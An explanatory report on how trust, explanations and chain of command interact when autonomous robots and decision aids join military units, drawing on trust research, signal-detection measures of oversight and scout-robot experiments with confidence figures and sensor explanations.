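# Explanation and Trust in Autonomous Systems Across Military Teams and Command Chains

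## What do trust, explanation and command mean when a machine joins a unit?

Human-machine teaming means giving people and machines a shared task in which the machine chooses some of its own actions. A machine or software agent in this role is an autonomous teammate. Armed forces are trying this with ground robots, drones that accompany crewed aircraft and software that advises staff officers. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes an American ambition to treat such machines as partners to soldiers as well as tools. It cites an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that a supply convoy with soldiers only in the lead truck would put 37 percent fewer of them at risk than current practice. Soldiers working beside the machine have to decide, often quickly, how far to depend on it, and officers who never see it at work have to decide how far to depend on what they hear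 about it. Explanations of the machine's decisions might help both groups decide, but they might also just reassure them.

### A scout robot reports that a building is safe

In an invented case, an infantry company has to cross a street before dawn, and a three-storey building overlooks it. A corporal sends in a small tracked robot, which chooses its own route through the rooms. After eleven minutes, her tablet shows the word "safe". She is the operator, the person who works directly with the machine and sees its outputs first hand.

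She passes the report on by radio. The leader of a neighbouring squad, who has never touched the robot, plans to move his people along the wall under the building's windows. The company commander, several streets back, reads one line about the building and approves the move. He is the superior commander, who holds authority and responsibility for the move but sees the robot's work only through reports.

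The corporal, the squad leader and the captain all now depend on the robot, in different ways. The corporal has watched it for weeks and remembers that it once missed a man lying behind a closed door. The squad leader has only indirect experience of the robot, meaning what he has learned from other people, so his trust in it is mostly trust in what the corporal and her friends have told him. The captain depends on both the robot and the corporal, and he can misjudge either. The robot's report may be wrong, or the corporal may be someone who would not notice an error.

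### Trust and reliance

*Trust Us*, a modelling paper on appropriate trust in AI, notes that researchers mostly take their definition of trust from one of two works. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that another agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people in firms, defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, even without any means of watching or controlling that party.

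*Trust Us* uses perceived risk to connect the definitions. A person weighs their attitude toward the other party against the perceived risk, and then forms an intention to depend on that party or not. The corporal may have the same opinion of her robot on a training range and on this street, yet she will be much less willing to depend on it here. Willingness is what matters to a unit in the field, so in this report trust means a person's willingness to depend on another party when the outcome is uncertain and matters.

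Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the robot's report. Lee and See describe a sequence from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, which circumstances can interrupt at any point. For example, an operator may trust a system fully but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on those they don't trust. Mayer and colleagues note that employees cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a powerful manager will punish any harm those colleagues do. Soldiers act under orders, so trust and reliance probably differ more in an army than in an office. If a squad walks under the windows because the captain ordered it to, its behaviour doesn't show whether it trusts the robot, so an experimenter has to record what people report separately from what they do.

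A teammate can be predictable without being trusted. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict what he will do, so nobody tells him anything. A robot that always misses people behind closed doors is also predictable, but no sensible squad would risk its safety on the robot's report on a building full of closed doors.

### Trust that fits the machine

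Trusting a machine beyond its real capability invites misuse, while trusting it too little leads to disuse. Lee and See describe an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost any benefit the controllers could have provided. Both examples come from civilian workplaces, but the errors are general.

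Calibrated trust matches how well the machine performs in the situation at hand. Most of the difficulty is in accounting for the situation. Lee and See add two properties to calibration, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in the machine's performance barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment, or to the machine as a whole. The corporal might trust the robot's heat camera in open rooms and discount it behind steel doors, which is high functional specificity. If she trusts it less once smoke drifts into the stairwell, she also shows temporal specificity. The squad leader, who has heard only that "the robot is good", shows neither kind of specificity.

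Operators need more than an accurate idea of a machine's overall reliability. They also need discrimination, the ability to separate its right outputs from its wrong ones. Suppose the robot reports 100 buildings clear and is right about 90. An operator who knows this error rate but accepts every report will send people into ten dangerous buildings. Another operator, who rejects ten reports at random to allow for the errors, will on average reject nine right reports and one wrong one. Neither has any discrimination, and each wrong report they accept is a case of overreliance. Automation bias, a tendency to favour the machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement, can lead to overreliance. For example, the squad leader might see a curtain move upstairs and go by the report anyway.

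### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues trace trust in a person to three perceived qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within a particular domain, so a fine analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so most people would not credit it to someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost. The qualities can vary independently, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust.

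Lee and See adapt ability, integrity and benevolence to machines as performance, process and purpose, though process matches integrity only roughly. Performance is what the automation does and has done, such as the scout robot's record over the last fifty buildings. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Explanations mainly provide this kind of information, such as which sensor readings led to "safe". Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether the present use falls within their intent. A note that they designed the robot to find armed men and did not consider gas leaks would be information about purpose. Lee and See expect trust that rests on a single basis to be volatile, which is a reason to supply more than a success rate. They also warn that information alone will not produce appropriate trust, because people take it in partly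 through analogy and feeling.

In the accounts Lee and See review, trust between people tends to begin with predictable behaviour and only later becomes faith, but trust in machines sometimes develops in the reverse order. In one process-control experiment, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with a high, faith-like trust in it, before they had much experience of its performance. A confident briefing could likewise lead a squad to trust a machine before they have seen much of how it performs.

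*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) presents a short questionnaire meant to measure trust in people, robots, AI systems and animals. The original version divides trust into performance trust (being reliable and capable) and moral trust (being sincere and ethical). Its sixteen items, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), include "consistent", "skilled", "candid" and "has integrity". A later version has five dimensions. The categories came from studies of how everyday people use words about trust, not from work with soldiers.

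Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, shows why the split matters in war. He imagines an AI that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but ignores whether civilians are nearby. It would perform well, yet the legal principle of proportionality, which weighs expected civilian harm against military gain, will often require a force not to strike. A rival system that strikes less reliably because its designers built in restraint could be more ethical. Wood concludes that trustworthiness should not be measured on a single scale, and adds that the same lethal drone might seem trustworthy to a unit fighting a conventional army and useless to peacekeepers. His argument is philosophical and not backed by an experiment, but the scout robot raises a smaller version of the same problem. Its report of "safe" may mean that no armed men are inside, while the captain could read it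 to mean that no family is sheltering in the cellar.

One can reasonably doubt whether anyone can hold moral trust in a robot. Lee and See observe that automation has no intentions of its own and reflects those of its designers, although people readily attribute motives to sophisticated machines. On that view, when the corporal calls her robot honest, she is judging the people who built and tested it, whether she knows it or not.

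### Explanations, and whether they are true

An explanation is information given to a particular person about why a machine decided or acted as it did. The same decision can be explained to a corporal with a heat map and to a captain in a sentence. Transparency is the broader property of showing what a machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier driving in a partly unmanned convoy, who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. Telling the soldier this makes the system more transparent without explaining any past decision.

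A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision. Suppose the corporal taps the word "safe" and her tablet lists three plausible reasons: no heat sources, no movement and no wires on the doors. But the robot's software reached its verdict mainly from undisturbed dust on the stairs, and a second program composed the list afterwards from readings a soldier would find relevant. The faithful explanation, "nobody has used the stairs", might have prompted her to ask about the roof. The plausible list gives her no reason to ask. If it raises her confidence and she goes on accepting the same wrong reports as before, its effect is reassurance, a rise in trust or confidence without any gain in discrimination. Even a faithful explanation about dust will not help an operator catch errors if she cannot make sense of it.

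### Machines that act and machines that advise

The scout robot acts when it chooses a route through the building, and it advises when it reports the building safe. Many military systems do only one of these. A decision aid recommends a course of action, or merely presents information, and a person decides. An autonomous system carries out choices itself. The best-known military definition covers the extreme case of an autonomous weapon, which U.S. Department of Defense policy describes as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites that definition but treats autonomy as a spectrum, and notes that even a system that only produces a picture of the battlefield influences the commander who looks at it.

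A decision aid gives its explanation before anyone moves, so the operator can use it to reject the advice. When a machine has already turned left into a courtyard, an explanation can inform an order to stop or the next mission, but it comes too late to prevent the turn. Oversight, the ability of people with authority to notice, question and stop or change a machine's decision, therefore needs time as well as information. Trust may also develop differently with physical robots, virtual agents and software hidden inside other systems, according to evidence reported by Konaev and colleagues. Who gives the directions seems to matter as well. In a study cited by Hepworth and colleagues, U.S. military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the people. This finding concerns the willingness of officers in training and provides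 little evidence about conduct in the field.

### The chain of command

Every soldier in the case answers to someone. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues quote it, says that a commander has authority, responsibility and accountability, and that a commander makes decisions and leads. Authority is the right to give orders and commit people and equipment. Responsibility is the duty to see that the task is done properly, and accountability is having to answer for the result. A robot has none of these, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, as Konaev and colleagues summarise them, leave people responsible for the development, use and outcomes of AI systems.

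Most Western armies claim to work by mission command, a style where superiors state purpose and limits and trust subordinates to choose how to act. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual, traces it to Prussian reformers who saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The central tool of mission command is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the conditions that should exist at its end. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it and act on it when the plan fails. Mission orders specify the result to achieve and leave the method to subordinates.

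The manual's example is a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the opposing Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant wrote that he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but he asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied with his plan and showed that he understood its purpose. So this kind of command involved explanation long before computers, with the commander explaining the goal and the subordinate explaining how he would pursue it. The trade outlet C4ISRNET reported that Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, called mission command "a management of trust" at an Army symposium on AI and autonomy.

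### Why trust in a corporal does not transfer to a robot

In the U.S. Army's account, trust between leaders and subordinates grows from shared experience and training, and from demonstrated competence, character and commitment. It also has to be mutual. A corporal will use her initiative more freely if she believes her captain trusts her and will stand by her decisions. A robot has no equivalent of this mutual trust. It may perform excellently, but it does not try harder because the captain thinks well of it, and it has been present during the squad's hardships without otherwise sharing them.

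Lee and See treat this missing symmetry as a basic reason for caution about applying findings about people to machines. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were delegating to an automatic controller, while others believed the same controller was a human operator. How participants thought others saw them affected delegation only when they believed their partner was human. Trust was also more closely tied to the decision to delegate when they knew it was a machine. One possible reason is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine. The simulation was very different from an infantry company, where rank settles much of the question of who is responsible, but the result shows that simply believing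 a partner is human or a machine can change how people delegate.

One reasonable objection is that soldiers often trust people they have never met. The Army manual tells commanders to assume a basic level of competence in newly attached units because they share doctrine and education. Similarly, Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of their schooling and the rules of their profession. Testing and certification could give a robot model comparable standing, but only up to a point. Lee and See warn that trust based on membership of a category is fragile in abnormal conditions, which are common in combat. An attached platoon that meets something new can also recall the commander's intent and ask a question.

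Hepworth and colleagues assess whether the usual principles of mission command apply to machines. Following earlier work, they mark competence and risk acceptance as applicable, several others as "yes and no", and mutual trust as "no". They suggest that a commander may instead develop confidence in a machine. Mayer and colleagues, however, cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who defines confidence as no longer considering the alternatives, and trust as choosing while aware that one may be disappointed. A commander who was confident in Luhmann's sense would have stopped questioning whether to rely on the machine.

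Although these concepts fit machines poorly, these writers would still give machines a place in the chain of command. Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", under which a machine would act within a commander's intent, and Wood would have soldiers start by treating opaque systems much as handlers treat dogs. Both proposals still leave a person to answer for the outcome. If someone fires from the third floor, the captain can ask the corporal why she passed on the report, and she will have to answer for that decision, with her reputation and perhaps her career at stake. He may learn more about the cause from the robot's log, but he will have to take up the failure with the corporal, whoever trained her, and the people who tested the robot and sent it to the company.

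## How can one tell whether an explanation improved oversight or only reassured?

Suppose the corporal's tablet gives reasons with every report, and after a month she says she trusts the robot more. The reasons may have shown her how good the robot is, or they may only have reassured her. The captain can't tell from her answer how she will respond to the next wrong report.

Trust can rise for reasons unrelated to how well a machine works. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report on research for the U.S. Air Force, describes a simulated ship-defence game in which sixty participants worked with a human or autonomous partner. Some were told to treat the partner as a teammate, others as a tool. The teammate framing raised ratings of trust, confidence and cohesion, but performance did not change.

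Even well-calibrated trust ratings may not help. In another of Shaw's simulations, 161 students supervised four drones whose software labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. In one version, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time and the others were always right. Students who knew these figures and got feedback after each response trusted the unreliable drone less than the others, while students without this information rated all four about the same. Shaw found that the better ratings did not improve performance; knowing how often a drone is wrong does not reveal which of its labels are wrong.

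### Counting what people accept

A better test counts how often operators accept machine outputs that researchers know to be right or wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses such decisions with signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer separates a signal from noise. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that people follow, and the false-alarm rate, which measures overreliance, is the share of incorrect advice that they follow.

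The usual measure of discrimination, d-prime, is the difference between these two acceptance rates after researchers convert each to a normal score:

d′ = z(rate of accepting right outputs) − z(rate of accepting wrong outputs)

A normal score is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, below which a given share of the curve lies. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 95 percent becomes 1.64. The underlying assumption is that the operator forms an impression of how sound each output is and accepts those that seem sound enough. D-prime is the distance between her average impressions of right and wrong outputs. When it is zero, she accepts both equally often.

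The table shows an invented example in which a machine makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. The same operator judges them with no explanation, with explanation A and with explanation B.

| Invented example | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 18 (90%) | 4 (20%) |
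| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 78 | 88 |
| d-prime | 0.84 | 0.36 | 2.12 |
| Total cost, if accepting a wrong output costs 10 and refusing a right one costs 1 | 116 | 184 | 48 |

Explanation A makes the operator's oversight worse, because she now catches two of the machine's twenty errors, down from ten without any explanation. She still makes four more correct decisions overall, counting a decision as correct when she accepts a right recommendation or refuses a wrong one. She also accepts 94 recommendations instead of 74, and would probably report more trust.

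Accuracy doesn't show this because four in five recommendations are right, so almost anything that makes her accept more will raise her score. If she accepted everything without looking, she would make 80 correct decisions, more than she makes with explanation A. Her overall acceptance rate is no better a guide. With explanation B she accepts 76 recommendations, barely more than the original 74, yet she catches 16 errors.

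Explanation A also makes her say yes more readily. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) calls this tendency bias and separates it from discrimination, which it calls sensitivity. One measure of bias is the criterion, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) calculates as minus half the sum of the two normal scores. A lower criterion means she says yes more readily. In the invented example, the criterion is −0.42 with no explanation, −1.46 with explanation A and −0.22 with explanation B.

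Researchers also have to be careful about what they count as a hit. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* randomly assigned online participants (290 after exclusions) to five designs, including no AI, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with an explanation. Participants judged whether a theme was present. A d-prime for finding themes would measure how well people do the task with the machine's help. It could rise because the machine is good at finding themes, even if nobody catches its errors.

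Small samples can also distort d-prime. A rate of exactly 0 or 100 percent has an infinite normal score, so researchers adjust it. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, adds a half to the count and one to the total in such cases. With 80 right outputs and only 20 wrong ones, this adjustment would give an operator who accepted everything a d-prime of about 0.52. That is better than the score for explanation A, even though she did not distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Publishing the raw counts or testing people on more wrong outputs avoids this confusion.

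The operator's own judgement also matters. The model in *Beyond AI advice* assumes that a person has already formed an answer, so the machine's advice can change the result only when the two disagree. In another invented case, an operator is right 70 percent of the time and a machine 80 percent, with unrelated errors. If the operator switches to the machine's answer in half the disagreements where the machine is right and a fifth of those where it is wrong, together they reach 79.2 percent accuracy. If she switches in 90 percent of both, they reach 79.0 percent. The scores are almost identical, but in the first case she ignores too much good advice, and in the second she can't tell good advice from bad. To separate these problems, an experimenter has to record her answer before she sees the machine's. This is easy in a laboratory, but often impossible in the field when a corporal can see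 a building only through the robot.

### What each error costs

If the corporal accepts a wrong "safe", a squad walks under occupied windows, whereas refusing a right one delays the company while somebody searches the building again. The cost row in the table is based on the assumption that accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as refusing a right one. Under that assumption, explanation A is by far the worst of the three arrangements.

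The ratio of ten is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Explanation A prevents twelve needless refusals but adds eight accepted errors, so it is better than no explanation only if an accepted error is less than one and a half times as harmful as a needless refusal. Explanation B is better than no explanation at any ratio, because the operator makes fewer errors of both kinds with it.

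In some military tasks, a needless refusal does more harm than an accepted error. A ship's crew that refuses a correct missile warning may lose the ship, while one that accepts a false alarm may waste only an interceptor. If a needless refusal is ten times as harmful as an accepted error, the total weighted harm is 58 with explanation A and 84 with explanation B. Accepting everything would reduce the total to 20, so at that ratio the operator's checking does more harm than good. The officer who answers for the outcome should therefore set the ratio before seeing which explanation did better.

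### What questionnaires can tell

Most defence studies still measure trust by asking people about it. One widely used questionnaire, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has twelve items on trust and distrust, each rated on a seven-point scale. Questionnaires are cheap, and reported trust matters in itself, because what a corporal says about a robot shapes what her friends expect of it.

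Trust surveys have well-known weaknesses. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists answers given because they sound acceptable, memory errors, and interruptions to the task. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024) warns that people tire of repeated surveys and anchor on their earlier answers. A soldier whose unit has just received an expensive new system may have further reasons to rate it favorably.

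Two trust questionnaires may not measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Sato, Braitman and colleagues, 2024) compared the checklist with a scale based on Lee and See's framework and found that they measure different constructs, so a rise on one can't simply be treated as a rise on the other. Researchers also often adapt questionnaires to their own machines, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) cautions that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undo its validation.

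A scale also has to register changes in trust when they occur. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) addresses this problem for teams that include autonomous agents, warning that existing surveys from research on people or on automation may miss what is particular to mixed teams. Anyone using the study's figures should also consult its *Corrigendum* (2025), published in the same proceedings. In a COVID-19 triage scenario, *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* found that two validated questionnaires, including Malle and Ullman's MDMT, were no more sensitive to changes in trust than a single question. A single question takes only a few seconds, which suits a busy exercise, but it doesn't show whether the changes in trust were deserved.

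Results with military pilots give more reason for caution. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 U.S. Army aviators perform four simulated flight tasks at once, any of which they could hand to automation. They measured each aviator's general propensity to trust automation beforehand and trust in this system after every trial. The two ratings were related, but neither predicted how much the aviators used the automation, though 17 people are too few to rule out a modest link. The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 percent reliable.

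### Takeovers and checks

Ranes and colleagues separate several behaviours that researchers often treat simply as trust. Delegation is handing over a task unprompted, compliance is handing it over when the system suggests it, and intervention is taking control back. In their experiment, reliance was the total time the automation was on. The distinctions matter because aviators complied more often when their workload was high, and delegated more often in tasks that needed continuous attention. A busy aviator may therefore accept a prompt without trusting the automation any more.

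Takeovers are just as hard to interpret. In Shaw's simulation, thirty participants defended a no-fly zone with an autonomous partner, which guarded a separate area. They received $50 each and stood to lose either $10 or $40 if they fell below a set score. Those who could lose $40 intervened in the partner's area more often, which Shaw reads as lower trust. Their scores were not significantly higher, so he suggests that they relied on the partner too little. But more enemies got through in the partner's area than in the participants' own, and fewer got through overall when the stakes were high, so some of the takeovers may have been good judgement.

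Whether people check the machine's work before accepting it is another useful sign. Hartzler, a researcher at the defence company CAE, compared a real-time trust rating with how often people verified or rejected a system's output, and found trusting behaviour more common when reported trust was high. So ratings sometimes track behaviour, perhaps more closely when people give them during the task. But the behaviour may still be mistaken. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), participants tended to follow a robot's reports about its own competence whether or not the reports were accurate, while their trust ratings changed only slightly. The paper attributes the small change partly to the rating scale.

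Counts of takeovers and checks are evidence about oversight only when researchers sort them by whether the machine was right. An operator who takes control mostly when the machine is failing can tell when it is wrong, while one who takes control just as often when it is working is acting only out of nervousness.

### Measuring a whole crew

In a crew, people's trust in each other also affects how they use the machine. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, looked for ways to measure this at the Army Research Laboratory. They used a simulation of Wingman, an armed robotic vehicle that a crew controls from another vehicle. In each pair of West Point cadets, one managed the robot's movement and the other its weapon, while a retired master gunner on the research team played their commander. The main analysis covers 12 pairs.

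The cadets filled in questionnaires on trust, team readiness, stress and workload after training and after each of two gunnery exercises. The researchers also scored the shooting on the Army's standard form, logged interventions, filmed faces, recorded speech, and measured heart rate and skin conductance with wristbands. They concluded that performance scores and self-reports do not capture much of what happens in a team. For instance, gunnery scores did not differ significantly between the exercises, although targets stayed up for 100 seconds in one and 50 in the other.

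The other instruments also had problems. Common methods for analysing team talk examine varied content or who speaks to whom, and they did not suit crews whose commander did most of the talking. The researchers therefore used the recordings to time each step from noticing a target to hitting it, but these times measure gunnery more than trust. The wristband's software had derived heart rates incorrectly, so they recalculated them from the raw signal. They also trained an algorithm to detect from the wristband data when a cadet was engaging a target. The best version used wrist movement, not heart rate or skin conductance, and reached 63 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

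Schaefer and colleagues call the work exploratory, and it did not validate any of these as a measure of team trust. They had no independent standard of trust to compare the measures with, and they varied the time limit but not the machine's accuracy. At the same laboratory, Crowell, Chhan and colleagues looked for indicators of team trust in similar data from soldiers in a combat-vehicle simulator. Those soldiers more closely resemble the people who would use such machines.

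The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop ways to assure that military AI is trustworthy. For CaTE's work on AI-enabled weapons, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame and a virtual environment to force-on-force exercises and live fire (*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). They argued that existing questionnaires were based mainly on civilians or on young personnel with little experience of soldiering. With advice from West Point, they wrote items asking soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy" on matters such as covering fire and avoiding fratricide.

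The questions in the questionnaire did not group together well. Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, on data from three of the events. Three of the resulting factors made some sense. They covered whether the weapon follows the mission plan and works, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction from the one expected. The researchers conceded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and partly blamed questions that were confusing or asked two things at once. The study had the right participants and much more realistic conditions than most, but its questionnaire had not yet been validated.

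Other researchers could build on the design of their live-fire event. Eighteen soldiers, in three groups, used a drone to drop training rounds on static targets, and the drone's level of success differed between groups. The event ended when all three drones had broken. Comparing the groups' ratings could show whether soldiers' trust follows a weapon's performance. To measure how well soldiers tell right outputs from wrong ones, researchers would also need to have each soldier accept or refuse individual outputs, and to know which ones are wrong.

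## Do explanations help the person working beside the machine?

Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested whether explanations help a robot's human teammates in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), using a virtual scout robot and online volunteers. Wang and Pynadath later ran a similar experiment with students at a military school. In both, explanations helped people notice when the robot was wrong. Army-sponsored experiments with planning software, convoys and squad robots mostly had similar results, although some of the extra information made no difference and some did harm.

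### What a machine can show its operator

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, proposed by researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory in 2014, sorts what an operator might need to know into three levels. Level 1 is what the machine is doing and plans to do, level 2 is its reasoning, and level 3 is what it predicts will happen. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes the model and the experiments that followed. The corporal's scout robot might show that it is heading for the roof (level 1), that it skipped a back room because rubble blocks the door (level 2), and that it should finish in four minutes (level 3).

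Uncertainty is harder to assign to a single level. The first experiments included it in level 3 because predictions are usually uncertain, but a robot's observations can be uncertain too. Later experiments therefore treated uncertainty as a separate addition to the levels.

Only level 2 is an explanation in the strict sense. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as Barnes and colleagues quote it, required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand and that gave traceable feedback on the system's status. A display with level 1 information could meet much of that requirement without giving any reasons.

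In most experiments, each level adds to the ones before it, so people who see the machine's predictions also see its reasoning and plans. This is realistic, but makes it hard to know whether predictions alone would have worked as well.

### How a decision becomes a sentence

Wang and colleagues generated their explanations automatically from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) that controlled the robot. A POMDP is a standard model for planning when a machine cannot observe everything that matters. The model contains the possible states of the world, including hidden facts such as whether gunmen are in a building, along with the robot's possible actions and their likely effects. It also contains the readings the sensors can give and the chance of each reading in each state. A reward function scores how good each outcome is, based for example on the teammate's health and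 the time spent.

Since the robot has no direct access to the hidden facts, it works with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Suppose, in an invented example, that it starts with a 30 percent belief that gunmen are in a building. Its camera misses gunmen 30 percent of the time and never reports gunmen who aren't there. If the camera detects nobody, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

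P(gunmen, given that the camera detects nobody) = (0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.11

The probability that the building is safe has risen from 70 to 89 percent. The robot then compares the expected loss from each report it could make. If an injury counts as a loss of 100 points and putting on protective gear as a loss of 5, reporting "safe" has an expected loss of about 11 points and reporting "dangerous" has a loss of 5, so the robot reports danger. If its designers had set the loss for an injury at 40 points, the expected loss from reporting "safe" would be about 4.6, and the robot would report the building as safe on the same evidence.

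Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for each part of the model, with gaps that the software fills in. The table paraphrases their examples.

| Part of the model | What the sentence tells the operator |
|---|---|
| Action | The doctor's office is safe |
| Belief | The robot is 67 percent confident in this assessment |
| Outcome likelihood | Entering without protective gear carries a 33 percent chance of injury |
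| Observation | The sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals |
| Sensor model | The image processing misses armed gunmen 30 percent of the time |
| Reward | Entering without gear would be dangerous, and wearing it costs a little time |

In SAT terms, the action is level 1, the outcome likelihood is level 3, and most of the rest is level 2. These explanations are faithful because the software fills the gaps with the same values that produced the decision, but they can still mislead. Suppose the camera in the invented example is broken and never detects anyone. Its reading carries no information, so the building is still only 70 percent likely to be safe. The robot will still display 89 percent because its model of the camera doesn't include the fault.

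### A scout robot with a faulty camera

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them $10 each. They excluded those with incomplete records and analysed data from the remaining 140. Three had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue, and only one was on active service.

The task resembled the corporal's. Each participant carried out three simulated reconnaissance missions in a foreign town, searching eight buildings in each. Before the participant entered a building, the robot scanned it with a chemical-weapons sensor, a camera and a microphone, and reported it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and as long to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation, and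 the team had to start the town again.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six robots. Three of the robots were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally reported a dangerous building as safe. Each type came in three versions. One gave only its verdict, another added a confidence figure, such as 78 percent, and the third added what each sensor had or hadn't detected. Each group had 18 to 31 people.

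| Average result | Confidence figure | Sensor observations | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot: missions completed | 97.1% | 93.7% | 52.2% |
| Faulty robot: correct decisions | 91.9% | 87.0% | 71.9% |
| Faulty robot: recommendations followed | 84.6% | 81.5% | 74.2% |
| Faulty robot: trust in its ability (1–7) | 6.15 | 6.07 | 4.31 |
| Faulty robot: feeling of understanding it (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.71 | 3.66 |
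| Perfect robot: missions completed | 94.7% | 91.7% | 77.4% |
| Perfect robot: correct decisions | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Perfect robot: trust in its ability (1–7) | 6.18 | 6.57 | 6.39 |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly increased mission success, correct decisions, trust and the feeling of understanding, but they did not significantly change how often people followed the robot's recommendations. With the perfect robot, explanations had no significant effect on any measure. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants had little reason to study the explanations because they never needed to question a robot that was always right.

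Explanations helped participants judge when the faulty robot was wrong, and did not just make them more willing to follow it. The robot was wrong about one time in six, so someone who followed every report would have made about 83 percent correct decisions. Participants did worse than this without explanations and better with them. To do better, they had to reject wrong reports more often than right ones.

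If a correct decision means following a right report or refusing a wrong one, the averages also allow a rough estimate of how selective participants were. Without explanations, they followed about 78 percent of the right reports and 57 percent of the wrong ones. With confidence figures they followed about 96 and 28 percent, and with sensor observations about 91 and 34 percent. D-prime, which measures how well people tell right reports from wrong ones, rises from about 0.6 without explanations to 2.3 with confidence figures and 1.8 with sensor observations. These are estimates from group averages, and participants who died and repeated a town may have met more wrong reports. Even so, they explain why the total number of recommendations people followed changed so little. Explanations led people to follow more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, and the two changes partly cancelled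 out.

### Why people trusted the faulty robot more

The rise in trust is harder to interpret. Explanations did not make the camera any less faulty, yet participants who saw confidence figures trusted the faulty robot almost exactly as much as others trusted the perfect one (6.15 and 6.18). The explanations seem to have reassured participants, and an officer who saw only these ratings might well conclude that the two robots were equally good.

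Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rise may seem problematic, but suggest that the explanations made the robot more useful. A robot that is sometimes wrong is a better teammate if it gives some sign of when. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which participants received an explanation before they started work. That explanation could not help participants judge a particular recommendation, so it served more as an excuse for the machine's errors.

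The participants' decisions support the more favourable reading, since people who were merely reassured would have followed more wrong reports. But participants could have trusted the robot more for both reasons. The questionnaire was about the robot's ability, and someone who has just completed three missions may credit the robot without separating its scouting from its explanations.

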